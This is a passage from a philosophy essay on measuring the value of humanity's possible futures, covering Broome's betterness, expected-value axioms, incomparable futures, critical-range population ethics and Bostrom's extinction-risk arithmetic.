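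Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, looks for events that are just plain good. Suppose my team beats yours in a football final. I call that good, you call it bad, and Thomson can't see how anyone would settle which of us is right. The same problem arises with life and death. Alfred shoots at Bertha and misses, and her survival seems a good event until we learn that she was villainously trying to kill him and now succeeds. Her survival was good for her and bad for him. Thomson concludes that the instruction to bring about the most good is meaningless, so a moral theory built on it gives us no advice.

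### Does "better" escape the objection?

Broome's approach needs only the relation "better than". *Weighing Goods* (1991) studies the structure of good by applying utility theory, a method from economics, to this relation. *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (1993) argues that anyone who knew which was better in every pair of alternatives would know everything about goodness. On this view, "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means only that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it.

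"Tall" works in much the same way, since a tall person is someone taller than a standard that the context supplies. Width, by contrast, has an absolute zero, so "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower. Broome looks for a similar zero of goodness, mainly in judgements that a life is worth living. He finds that most such judgements are really comparisons, and that the one exception uses the wrong sense of "good" for ethics. His conclusion suits expected-value arguments, since the formula depends only on differences.

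Still, replacing "good" with "better" doesn't supply the missing noun, since we can ask "a better what?" just as easily as "a good what?". Thomson treats "better" as the comparative of "good", and Metapsychology's review *Goodness & Advice* reports that she also rejects a universal notion of "better". Broome's answer removes the worry about an absolute zero, but Geach's worry was about the standard of comparison. Broome says that we ordinarily call sun better than rain, but Geach could reply that sun is better for a picnic and rain is better for a crop.

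Another of Broome's examples is more awkward for Geach. People debate the best way to cope with the suffering of refugees, and the standard seems to be that things should go well for everyone concerned. Foot herself came close to accepting such a standard. As Voorhoeve describes her view, one everyday use of "a good state of affairs" is to pick out the kinds of things a benevolent person should want. We could therefore call one future better than another if an impartially benevolent person should want it more. This is a real standard, although it leaves open exactly what such a person should want.

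For Foot, benevolence was only one virtue among several, and justice might forbid what benevolence would welcome. This restricts what we may do to bring about a better future, but it doesn't make "better" meaningless. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) accepts the restriction, denying that we must always maximise the good by whatever means. He also suspects that even people who reject the idea of a good outcome will need some substitute for it to make sense of the claim that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. That claim clearly makes sense, and nearly everyone would accept it. This seems enough to defeat the view that comparisons between whole futures are always senseless, though it doesn't show that every comparison has an answer.

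Replacing "better" with "better for someone" would also leave out most of what people fear about extinction. Broome points out that living can't be better for a person than never having lived, because if she had never lived, there would have been no one for whom that was worse. "Better for" therefore covers the deaths of people alive at the time, but not the absence of all later generations. Anyone who thinks their absence matters needs an impersonal sense of "better".

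### Four axioms and what they deliver

An ordering doesn't by itself provide a scale. One horror film can be scarier than another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but it isn't obvious that there are amounts of scariness. For betterness, a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s turns the ordering into a cardinal scale. They had preferences in mind, but Broome applies the theorem to betterness because its proof uses only the relation's formal properties, so it holds for any relation that satisfies four axioms.

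*Completeness* means that, for any two prospects, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. This is a strong assumption, since some moral views don't rank every pair of futures.

*Transitivity* means that if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Broome considers this a fact of logic about all comparatives, including "taller".

*Continuity* means that if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Someone who would not accept any risk of extinction, however tiny, to turn a modest future into a great one rejects this axiom.

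*Independence* means that mixing two prospects with a third, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order. Suppose X is better than Y, and a coin toss decides whether we get Z instead. If the coin lands heads, we get Z whichever we chose. If it lands tails, we get X or Y, and X is better. So the toss gives us no reason to change our minds. (MacAskill's footnote uses the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which usually belongs to a different condition.)

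If betterness satisfies all four axioms, there is a value function such that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. Any other function with this property differs only in its zero and unit, as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit.

The main steps of the proof also show where the numbers come from. Suppose future F is exactly as good as a 60% chance of some excellent future, with extinction otherwise, and future G is as good as a 20% chance of it. Now take a prospect with a 30% chance of F and a 70% chance of G. By independence, we can replace F and G with the gambles that match them, and the prospect gets neither better nor worse. Only two final outcomes remain, and the overall chance of the excellent one is

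$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

This is also the prospect's expected value if F is worth 0.6 and G is worth 0.2. Any other prospect made up of futures between extinction and the excellent one reduces in the same way to a single probability of the excellent future, and a higher probability is better. Averaging by probability therefore follows from the axioms and is not an extra rule that someone could accept or reject after defining value this way.

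Whether betterness satisfies the axioms is both a moral and a formal question. In *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, Broome argues that overall betterness and betterness for each individual both satisfy them.

### Putting a future on the scale

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use the theorem to put numbers on futures in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future, roughly as good a future as humanity could realistically hope for, a value of 1. To find the value of any future F in between, one looks for the probability $p$ at which two prospects are equally good:

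- F for certain
- a probability $p$ of the best feasible future, and otherwise extinction

The value of the gamble is $p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p$, so the value of F is $p$ too.

Their example of an apparently wonderful future is "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Someone could try to find the value of this future by comparing it with a series of gambles.

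| Chance of the best feasible future (otherwise extinction) | Her judgement | Value of common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The utopia is better | Above 0.5 |
| 90% | The gamble is better | Below 0.9 |
| 70% | The utopia is better | Above 0.7 |
| 80% | They are equally good | 0.8 |

She can now use the result to compare options she has never considered. One policy offers an 85% chance of common-sense utopia and a 15% chance of extinction, so its expected value is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Another offers a 70% chance of the best feasible future and a 30% chance of extinction, so its expected value is 0.7. The riskier policy is slightly better by her own standards.

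The same method gives a meaning to "twice as good". Moorhouse and MacAskill call one future more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than the second for certain. In *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, a shorter statement of the idea on LessWrong, extinction comes a few hundred years from now. The delay makes the comparison cleaner in one respect, because near-term extinction would kill the person making the judgement and everyone she loves, while extinction in a few centuries would mostly mean the loss of later generations. Extinction is the zero point in both versions, and the two zero points are almost equal in value if the long-term future is astronomically valuable, but very different if present people account for most of what matters.

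Some futures are worse than extinction, and we can find their value by asking a slightly different question. Suppose a gamble with an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of some dystopia is exactly as good as extinction. If extinction has a value of 0, the best feasible future a value of 1 and the dystopia a value of $v$, then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × $v$ = 0, so $v$ = −4.

### How good is the best feasible future?

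Moorhouse and MacAskill set the top of the scale at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If 10,000 equally likely futures were ranked by some moral view, only about one would be better than this benchmark. Using the best physically possible future instead would tie the scale to an outcome with almost no chance of happening.

Their definition needs a small repair. They call any future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile a "best feasible future" and give all such futures a value of 1, even though some are better than others. It is simpler to give the value 1 to the future at the percentile itself and let better ones have values above 1.

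A percentile also depends on whose probabilities we use. If we used the reader's own at the time of reading, she could never discover that the best feasible future was better or worse than she had thought. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also don't want to assume that there is a uniquely correct, objective set of probabilities. They instead use the probabilities held by an imaginary observer who knows far more than we do but still can't predict the results of chaotic processes, and they call this distribution "pseudo-objective".

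They also want "best feasible future" to keep referring to the same future when the world's prospects change. Suppose the 99.99th-percentile future contains 1,000 units of good and a typical future contains 100, so the typical future is worth 0.1. Then suppose we double the good in every possible future. If the benchmark moved with the distribution, the typical future would be worth 200 divided by 2,000, which is still 0.1, and the scale would show no improvement. If the benchmark stayed fixed at 1,000, the typical future would be worth 0.2.

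This makes the benchmark well defined, but nobody knows what it looks like. MacAskill himself thinks we should assume we have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like". So the person who gave common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 was comparing it with a future she could not picture.

She can avoid the problem for many decisions. The theorem lets us assign 0 and 1 to any two outcomes that differ in value. If none of the policies before her could lead to anything better than common-sense utopia, she can give that a value of 1 and ignore the best feasible future. The benchmark matters more when choosing between preventing extinction and improving the futures in which we survive, because it determines how much those futures could improve.

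### Does the number measure goodness or caution?

A person might put common-sense utopia at 0.8 because she thinks it contains 80% of the good in the best feasible future. Or she might think it contains only 64% and dislike gambling with humanity's survival. If her caution works by taking the square root of the amount of good, she gives the same answer, since $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$. If she applies the square root to every future, she will rank every possible gamble exactly as someone would who is indifferent to risk and takes those square roots to be the true amounts of good, so no further questions about gambles could reveal which description fits her.

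Economists and philosophers have argued over this problem since 1955, when the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about social welfare. Its first premise is that each person's preferences and society's ranking of prospects all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Its second is that two prospects are equally good for society whenever every individual is indifferent between them. Together they imply that the value of a prospect for society is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi thought this supported utilitarianism.

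Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent how people rank gambles, and that Harsanyi had not shown that they measure how well off people are. John Weymark later developed the objection in detail. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her wellbeing, and society ranks distributions by total utility. If two people have wellbeing of 16 and 4, their utilities are 4 and 2. If both have wellbeing of 9, their utilities are both 3. Total utility is 6 in either case, so society is indifferent between the two distributions. A utilitarian would prefer the first, because its total wellbeing is 20 rather than 18. This society satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions without being utilitarian about wellbeing.

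Broome gives his answer in *Weighing Goods*, which Vallentyne's *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics* calls a sophisticated defence of utilitarianism for fixed populations. Broome accepts that the theorem alone doesn't show that utility measures good, but he asks what it would mean for the true amount of good to be something else. We can't measure goodness directly. We compare differences in good by considering situations in which we have to weigh them against each other, and gambles are an important case. To judge that a gamble is worth taking is to judge that the possible gain outweighs the possible loss, given their probabilities. If our idea of an amount of good comes from such judgements, "64% of the good, plus caution" may be no different from "80% of the good".

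This would be a good answer if we weighed amounts of good only in gambles, but we also weigh benefits to one person against benefits to another. Someone might be convinced, for reasons unrelated to risk, that two equally happy and completely separate civilisations contain twice as much good as one. She then has a second measure of good, which could differ from the first. Broome himself, in the essay on economics discussed in the first section, found it hard to believe that risk is never bad in itself.

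The ambiguity does little harm to someone who only wants to rank prospects. Her 0.8 is the right number to put into her expected-value formula, whatever mixture of goodness and caution produced it. The ambiguity matters more when a number comes from something other than her choices between gambles. Compare a million lives for certain with a $10^{-8}$ chance of $10^{16}$ lives, and suppose that neither option contains anything else of value. If value is proportional to the number of lives, the gamble is worth $10^{8}$ and the certainty $10^{6}$. If value is the square root of the number of lives, the gamble is worth $10^{-8} \times 10^{8} = 1$ and the certainty is worth 1,000. If the lives are equally good, both value functions rank outcomes by total welfare, as the total view requires, but they rank these two options in opposite orders.

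So Bostrom's multiplication requires neutrality towards risk in the number of lives, as well as the total view's ranking of outcomes. Harsanyi's argument offers some support for this neutrality. Suppose ten people are in danger, and we can either save five of them, chosen at random, or toss a coin that saves all ten or none. Each person has a 50% chance of survival either way. If all ten are indifferent between the two options, Harsanyi's assumption implies that society should be indifferent too, even though the coin toss is riskier overall. Anyone who prefers the safer option has to let something other than the individuals' prospects decide. But this argument compares the prospects of a fixed group of people, and there is no such group when the gamble decides whether future generations exist.

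### Is the definition circular?

We wanted a value function to help us choose between gambles. Under this definition, we can't work out the function without already knowing which gambles are better, and if we know that, we don't seem to need the function.

Part of the reply is that the definition uses judgements about which prospects are better, which are different from choices. A government might gamble with its people's future because its leaders are impatient or want to win an election, and that choice would not be evidence of how good the outcomes are.

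The definition is also useful because a few simple judgements settle many complicated ones. Suppose the person who put common-sense utopia at 0.8 also compares gambles involving a permanent but fairly mild dictatorship, and puts the dictatorship at 0.1. She then has to choose between two policies.

| Outcome | Value | Chance under policy A | Chance under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 40% | 25% |
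| Common-sense utopia | 0.8 | 30% | 55% |
| Mild dictatorship | 0.1 | 20% | 5% |
| Extinction | 0 | 10% | 15% |
| Expected value | | 0.66 | 0.695 |

Few people could compare these policies from the percentages alone. Her two earlier judgements imply that policy B is better, despite its higher risk of extinction. If she still feels sure that policy A is better, her judgements conflict, and she must give up one of them or reject an axiom. She might reconsider the 0.8, because she was never very sure of it.

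If someone has no idea whether common-sense utopia is better than a 50% chance of the best feasible future, the definition won't help her decide. She needs moral reasons, such as a view about whether a larger population makes the future better. The value function represents the judgements she reaches from those reasons, so it shouldn't be offered as a reason for them.

Defining value by choices between gambles limits what an expected-value argument can prove. "Reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value" then means that reducing it offers the best prospect. A critic who accepts the axioms and all the probabilities can deny this without miscalculating, because she has a different value function. To persuade her, one would have to show that comparisons she already accepts commit her to the conclusion. One could start from Bostrom's assumption that two similar lives are worth twice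 as much as one, if she agrees with it and also applies it to gambles.

### Can anyone make these judgements reliably?

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it is very hard to reason clearly about the value of the future, and that biases have more influence when neither experience nor theory constrains our judgements. They suspect that we overrate futures that seem just within reach. People often think one more thing would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and want something else. In the same way, the inhabitants of common-sense utopia might agree that life had improved enormously but see far more room for improvement than we can, in which case 0.8 is too high.

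We may also give too little weight to the size of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think one galaxy full of flourishing life might be worth billions of times as much as a civilisation that never left the solar system, but the two don't feel that different when we imagine them. Their illustration puts common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on a view where value grows in proportion to resources, and at 0.8 on some views that put an upper limit on value. People living in that utopia might not notice what was missing, because a larger population needn't make anyone's own life better.

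People are inconsistent about gambles even when the stakes are familiar. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four out of five took the certain sum. But when the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, nearly two-thirds preferred the 20% chance of 4,000. The second choice is the first with every probability divided by four, so independence requires the same answer. No value function fits both majority choices, because the first implies that 3,000 pounds is worth more than 80% of what 4,000 is worth, and the second implies that it is worth less.

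Someone valuing common-sense utopia can test herself for the same effect. If it is worth 0.8, then a 25% chance of it should be as good as a 20% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise in both cases. If she strongly prefers the 20% chance, her first answer probably reflected the attraction of certainty. When the gambles are over money, some people defend that attraction by saying that losing a gamble when you could have had a sure thing brings disappointment, which makes the outcome worse. That defence is weaker here, since nobody would be left after extinction to feel disappointed. If she still believes, after careful thought, that certainty matters in itself, she rejects independence, and the method can't give her a value function.

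One reply to all these doubts is that a definition doesn't also have to be a way of measuring. The definition of a metre gives meaning to the distance to a star, although nobody has measured that distance with a ruler. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define what the numbers mean, but they base their conclusions on general theories about how value depends on resources, happiness and suffering, rather than on surveys of how people feel about gambles with extinction. This helps with the biases as long as the theories are more trustworthy than the intuitions they replace, which isn't guaranteed. MacAskill says he worries about being led astray by such abstract arguments.

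Another reply is that a rough number is often enough to make a decision. The government in the first section had to know whether a modest future was worth more than 0.6. If she and other careful judges put it between 0.7 and 0.9, their errors don't affect the choice. But if their answers run from 0.0001 to 0.8, the choice depends on who is right, and they can't find that out by asking more precise questions about gambles.

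Rough judgements are a bigger problem when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose we give a future of $10^{16}$ lives a value of 1 and want to know the value of saving a million lives. Finding it directly would mean judging whether saving them is as good as a one-in-ten-billion chance of that future, and nobody has a reliable feeling for such odds. We could instead work upwards through ten easier comparisons, each time asking whether one outcome is as good as a 10% chance of the next. But if every answer were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the final value would be wrong by a factor of about a thousand, which is larger than the factor of a hundred by which Bostrom's calculation favoured reducing the risk.

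## What if some futures cannot be ranked against each other?

Someone who can't say exactly how good common-sense utopia is may be bad at judging such things, or there may be no exact value to find. The theorem behind the 0-to-1 scale excludes the second possibility because it assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Many philosophers think this can fail when the options are very different, as whole futures can be.

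### A small improvement that settles nothing

Imagine two futures that last equally long. In Garden, ten billion people at a time live peacefully on a restored Earth, close to their families and traditions. In Voyage, a hundred billion people at a time live around many stars, with more art and discovery but also more loneliness and danger. Suppose that neither seems better, even after long thought.

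We can test whether Garden and Voyage are equally good by improving one of them slightly. Garden-plus is the same as Garden, except that everyone gets an extra week of good health, so it is better than Garden. If Garden and Voyage were equally good, Garden-plus would also be better than Voyage. But a week of good health doesn't seem to settle a comparison between two such different civilisations. If it doesn't, Garden and Voyage are not equally good, even though neither is better than the other.

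Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), call this small-improvement argument the most influential one for the view that some options cannot be ranked against each other. In their example, a better meal on the flight to Reykjavik would not settle the choice between a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul.

A sceptic will say that one future is better and we just don't know which. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with the example of choosing between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You can judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of. But nobody has that kind of authority on which civilisation is better, so the reply doesn't help much with Garden and Voyage.

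Chang also has a more abstract argument, which does apply to them. It uses a long series of Gardens, each giving everyone one more minute of good health than the last. The first is clearly worse than Voyage and the last is clearly better. If a single minute can't turn a worse future into a better one, some version in the middle must be neither better nor worse than Voyage. That version can't be equally good either, because then half a minute less would make it worse than Voyage and half a minute more would make it better, so a single minute would turn a worse future into a better one.

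This argument looks like the old one that everyone is bald, since losing one hair never makes a man bald. Chang denies that they are the same argument, but the resemblance is one reason some philosophers think that apparent failures of ranking are just vagueness. Ignorance probably also explains many of our difficulties in comparing futures, but completeness fails if there is even one pair that it doesn't explain.

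### Incomparable, on a par or vague?

The philosopher Joseph Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, so there is no truth about how good one is relative to the other.

Chang thinks this overlooks a fourth possibility, which she calls being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo seem to be neither equally creative nor one more creative than the other. Talentlessi, an imaginary and terrible sculptor, is less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. We can get from Talentlessi to Michelangelo by a series of small improvements, each in a single respect. Chang finds it implausible that any one of these steps could turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not. So Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too, and if he is not more, less or equally creative, they must stand in some other relation. Her critics question the premise about small steps, which again resembles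 the one about hairs.

Broome explains this without introducing a new relation. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's edited book, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange, and the bluish purple definitely isn't. Some purples in between are neither definitely redder than the orange nor definitely not, because "redder than" is vague. We could make it precise in many ways, which Broome calls sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. On this view, Voyage is better than Garden on some sharpenings of "better" and worse on others.

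Broome once supported the vagueness view with his collapsing principle, which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The principle rules out pairs of futures where definitely neither is better and they definitely aren't equally good. He now accepts that it has exceptions. The philosopher Luke Elson likes to take his holidays in large countries, but doesn't care how large they are. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland for Elson, so France is definitely large. But it also implies that China is definitely better than France, so France is definitely not large. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. Elson himself accepts the vagueness view, and his *Incommensurability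 as Vagueness* (2017) defends it without the principle.

Chang objects that we can settle a vague question by stipulation. If a man is borderline bald, we can decide to call him bald, and there is nothing further to find out. But if a government stipulates that Voyage is better than Garden, the question of which is better stays open. Some defenders of vagueness say that it only feels open because the stakes are so high. Chang answers that the question also feels open when a teacher compares two very different finger paintings, where almost nothing is at stake. This seems a real difficulty for Broome, though perhaps a smaller one than Chang faces in positing a new kind of comparison.

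### Using many value functions at once

If two futures can't be ranked against each other, a single value function can't represent that, however we explain it. The function gives each future a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so it ranks every pair. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out that such items can't even be placed on a scale that shows only their order.

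We can use a set of value functions instead of a single one. One prospect is better than another if every function in the set gives it a higher expected value. If some functions give a higher expected value to one prospect and some to the other, neither is better. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that an ordering, even an incomplete one, can be represented this way if it satisfies independence, transitivity and a suitable form of continuity.

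The government in the earlier example is choosing between a modest future and a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability $p$ and extinction otherwise. Suppose the modest future has no exact value, and for every value from 0.3 to 0.8 the set contains a function that assigns it that value. The gamble's expected value is $p$ on all of these functions.

| Chance of the best feasible future | Functions that favour the gamble | Verdict |
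|---|---|---|
| 90% | All | The gamble is better |
| 60% | Those that put the modest future below 0.6 | Neither is better |
| 20% | None | The modest future is better |

Raising the chance from 60% to 61% improves the gamble on every function but still doesn't make it better than the modest future, which is a numerical example of the small-improvement argument.

The precision the government needs depends on the decision. At 90%, an exact figure would not help. At 60%, narrowing the range to between 0.3 and 0.55 would be enough to decide, even though that range is still wide.

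Two policies can be ranked even when their ranges of expected value overlap, provided one is better on every value function. Suppose one policy gives a 50% chance of the modest future and another gives a 60% chance, with extinction otherwise. Their expected values run from 0.15 to 0.4 and from 0.18 to 0.48, but the second policy is better on every function, because whatever the modest future is worth, a 60% chance of it is worth more than a 50% chance. So a policy that only makes extinction less likely can be clearly better even if nobody can say how good survival would be, as long as survival is better than extinction on every function.

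### Is adding people neutral?

Many people think that creating a person with an ordinary life makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome (2000), in *Cost-benefit analysis and population*, notes that this is why economists usually ignore changes in population when they evaluate policies.

If adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse at several levels of welfare, it can't leave the world equally good at more than one of them. Suppose that adding Ann at welfare 2 left the world exactly as good as before, and adding her at welfare 3 did too. The two enlarged worlds would then be equally good, although Ann is better off in one and nobody is worse off. Broome concludes that there is only one neutral level, but that it may be very vague. In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash instead holds that the worlds with and without the extra person are on a par across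 a range of welfare levels.

Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, sets out the arithmetic that such views share. Where a critical-level view subtracts one fixed amount from each person's welfare, a critical-range view repeats the calculation for every amount $q$ in a range, so that the value of a population $X$ relative to $q$ is

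$$v_q(X) = \sum_i \left( w(x_i) - q \right)$$

where $w(x_i)$ is the welfare of life $x_i$. One population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as great for every $q$. This is a set of value functions, with one function for each $q$.

Thornley compares one person at welfare 5 with three people at welfare 2, using a range from 0 to 4. When $q$ is 0, the totals are 5 and 6, so the larger population comes out ahead. When $q$ is 4, they are 1 and −6, so the smaller one does. Neither is better. (The critical level need not be the point at which a life is neutral for the person living it, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga emphasise in *The structure of critical sets*.)

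If each of the $10^{16}$ future lives in Bostrom's calculation has a welfare of 10, then under the same range they add between $6 \times 10^{16}$ and $10 \times 10^{16}$ units, depending on $q$, so survival is clearly better than extinction. If each has a welfare of 3, they add between $-10^{16}$ and $3 \times 10^{16}$, and the view doesn't rank survival above extinction. A critical range therefore raises the quality of life that the future must reach before its loss is clearly bad, but it doesn't make extinction neutral in general.

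### Greedy neutrality

This kind of neutrality has a strange side effect, which Broome calls greediness. Suppose one person has welfare 20, and we lower it to 19 and add someone at welfare 2. We have harmed one person and made a supposedly neutral addition, so the change ought to be bad overall. But the total rises from 20 to 21 when $q$ is 0 and falls from 16 to 13 when $q$ is 4, so the outcome is neither better nor worse than before. Thornley shows that this holds however far we reduce the first person's welfare, provided we add enough people in the neutral range.

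Suppose that extinction would deprive each of the 8 billion people alive today of 30 units of welfare, or $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ in total, and that survival would lead to $10^{16}$ later people with a welfare of 3 each. When $q$ is 4, those later people count for $-10^{16}$, which far outweighs the loss to people alive today. So survival is no longer clearly better, even though everyone alive wants to survive and later generations were supposed to be neutral.

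Broome's vague neutral level has the same problem, and he admits that it leads to "incredible implications for cost-benefit analysis". Most large policies affect how many people will be born, so greedy neutrality could leave hardly any of them clearly good or bad. Thornley lists several philosophers who accept greediness, including Wlodek Rabinowicz and Johann Frick. They can say that adding a life may count for something even if it makes the world neither better nor worse. That is correct, but it gives up much of neutrality's appeal, since people who call new lives neutral usually want to ignore them when comparing outcomes.

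Thornley finds a worse case, involving lives that consist only of dreamless sleep, with nothing good or bad in them. If such lives are in the neutral range, then adding enough of them to a wonderful population makes it no better than a population of people in agony. Moving the range up or down doesn't solve the problem, because the range will then contain some lives with a little happiness and no suffering, or a little suffering and no happiness, and adding these has a similar effect.

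Critical ranges also can't explain why two populations of the same size might be impossible to rank. With $n$ people in each, the view subtracts $nq$ from both totals, so $q$ cancels out and the population with more total welfare always ranks higher. But it seems just as hard to compare a turbulent life of great highs and lows with a dull one of background music and potatoes. Adding ketchup would improve the dull life, but the two lives would still be hard to compare.

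Thornley therefore puts the imprecision inside each life, in the rate at which happiness makes up for suffering. In his simplest version, happiness gets a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and suffering gets the remainder of 1. Take a life with 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and another with 10 and 6. At a happiness weight of 0.4 they score 1 and 0.4, and at 0.6 they score 2 and 3.6, so neither life is better than the other. An empty life scores 0 at every weight, so adding one can't cancel out good or bad elsewhere, while adding a life of pure happiness always makes the world better.

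On this view, a future is clearly better than no future if it contains more than one and a half times as much happiness as suffering, since $0.4h$ is then greater than $0.6s$. It is clearly worse if it contains less than two-thirds as much. In between, the two cannot be ranked, and adding enough mixed lives in this range can still make a future unrankable despite its other goods or harms. Thornley accepts this because such lives contain real goods and real bads. This result seems easier to believe than the case of dreamless sleep.

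Critical levels and ranges also face an objection about where one life ends and another begins. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley imagines a machine that replaces some of Emile's cells with those of a different person. Emile has a welfare of 5 before he enters, and whoever walks out has a welfare of 4. If this is all one life, a critical level of 4 gives it a value of 9 − 4 = 5. If it is two lives, their combined value is (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1. If there is a sharp boundary between the two cases, replacing a few more cells lowers the value from 5 to 1. With a critical range, the same small change can take an outcome from clearly better than some alternatives to unranked against them. Defenders can make the subtraction grow gradually as more cells are replaced, but Thornley has further objections to that. He thinks these cases should make us more confident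 in the total view, and so more willing to work on preventing extinction.

### Do gaps in the ranking lead to bad choices?

If no option is at least as good as all the others, a decision-maker can't follow the instruction to choose the best one. The economist Amartya Sen suggested a weaker rule: choose any option that isn't worse than any other available option. Under this rule, the government with the 60% gamble may choose either policy.

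This freedom can lead to a worse prospect when there is more than one decision. Suppose the modest future is again worth anything from 0.3 to 0.8. This year, the government turns down a 65% chance of the best feasible future and keeps the modest one. Next year, it gives up the modest future for a 60% chance of the best. Sen's rule allows both choices, but together they leave the country with a 40% risk of extinction instead of 35%, with no compensating benefit. Many decision theorists take such cases as a reason to think that a rational agent's preferences must be complete.

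Broome discusses the same puzzle using Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in wartime between staying with his mother and leaving France to join the Free French. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain and then takes a dangerous one the next day. If "better" is merely vague, Broome can explain what went wrong. On every sharpening, at least one of the two choices was a mistake. The government's case works in the same way:

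- If the modest future is worth more than 0.65, it was wrong to give it up for a 60% chance.
- If it is worth less than 0.6, it was wrong to turn down the 65% chance.
- If it is worth something in between, both choices were wrong.

So the government definitely made a mistake, although there may be no answer to which choice it was.

Chang thinks there need not have been a mistake. If one option were always best or tied for best, people would only have to find out what they should do, and would never decide for themselves what to make of their lives. She thinks that hard choices leave room for such decisions, and that being free to change direction, even when it leaves you worse off, is part of a rational life. This view is attractive when someone gives up banking for interior design and later takes a worse job in banking, but much less so when changing direction imposes a five-point increase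 in the risk of extinction on people who had no part in the decision.

Another reply is that the government can avoid the loss without a complete ranking of futures. It could pick any one function from the set and use it for both decisions. With the function that values the modest future at 0.7, for example, it would keep the modest future each time. The choice of 0.7 is arbitrary, but sticking to it prevents the loss. Or the government could remember what it has turned down and refuse anything worse. Elson argues that the student is bound by roughly this rule once he has stayed. Broome disagrees, because the first choice may have been the mistake. If both routes to Britain were clearly better than staying, a student who had wrongly turned down the safe one should still take the dangerous one. A government that always kept its choices consistent with its past decisions could likewise fail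 to correct a bad one.

In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare introduced a puzzle known as opaque sweetening, which involves only one choice. To adapt it to futures, suppose a coin toss has already determined which of two programmes, red or blue, will lead to Garden and which to Voyage, but nobody knows how the coin landed. The blue programme will also give everyone an extra week of good health. Should we choose it?

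It seems obvious that we should prefer blue, since each programme has a 50% chance of leading to Garden and a 50% chance of leading to Voyage, and blue adds a week of good health either way. But suppose we learned how the coin had landed. We would then be choosing between Garden and a slightly improved Voyage, or between Voyage and a slightly improved Garden, and blue would not be better in either case. If we already know that we would have no reason to prefer blue once we learned the result, it is hard to see why we must prefer it now.

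Hare thinks we should take the improvement. The rule for sets of value functions gives the same answer, because the extra week raises blue's expected value on every function. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that this requirement conflicts with a plausible principle that you may choose either option if only value matters and you are certain that neither has more of it.

Whether Schoenfield's principle applies depends on which of the three explanations of hard comparisons is right. If Garden and Voyage are incomparable or on a par, we can be certain that neither programme leads to a better future than the other, so the principle applies. If "better" is vague, we can't be certain of this, because every way of making the word precise ranks one future above the other or ranks them as equally good. Broome can therefore agree with Hare without rejecting the principle.

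Large policies resemble the blue programme, since they change both which future comes about and how good each possible future would be. If Schoenfield is right, we could permissibly reject a policy that made every possible future a little better overall, just because it also changed which one we would get. That seems a good reason to side with Hare and compare whole prospects.

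## Whose lives count, and how does that change the choice?

Two people can agree about what makes a life good and still disagree about extinction, because one counts everyone who might ever live and the other counts only people alive today. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone and concludes that a small improvement in humanity's chance of survival is worth a delay of millions of years. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only existing people and finds that a gamble with a 96% chance of killing them all could raise their life expectancy.

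### Ten million years for one percentage point

The 2003 paper begins with the lives lost by delaying the settlement of space. A civilisation that had spread among the stars could support people with energy that now goes unused. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about $10^{13}$ stars. If an average star could support $10^{10}$ people, the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$ at a time. A century has about three billion seconds, so if each life lasts a century, more than $10^{13}$, or ten trillion, potential lives are lost for every second of delay.

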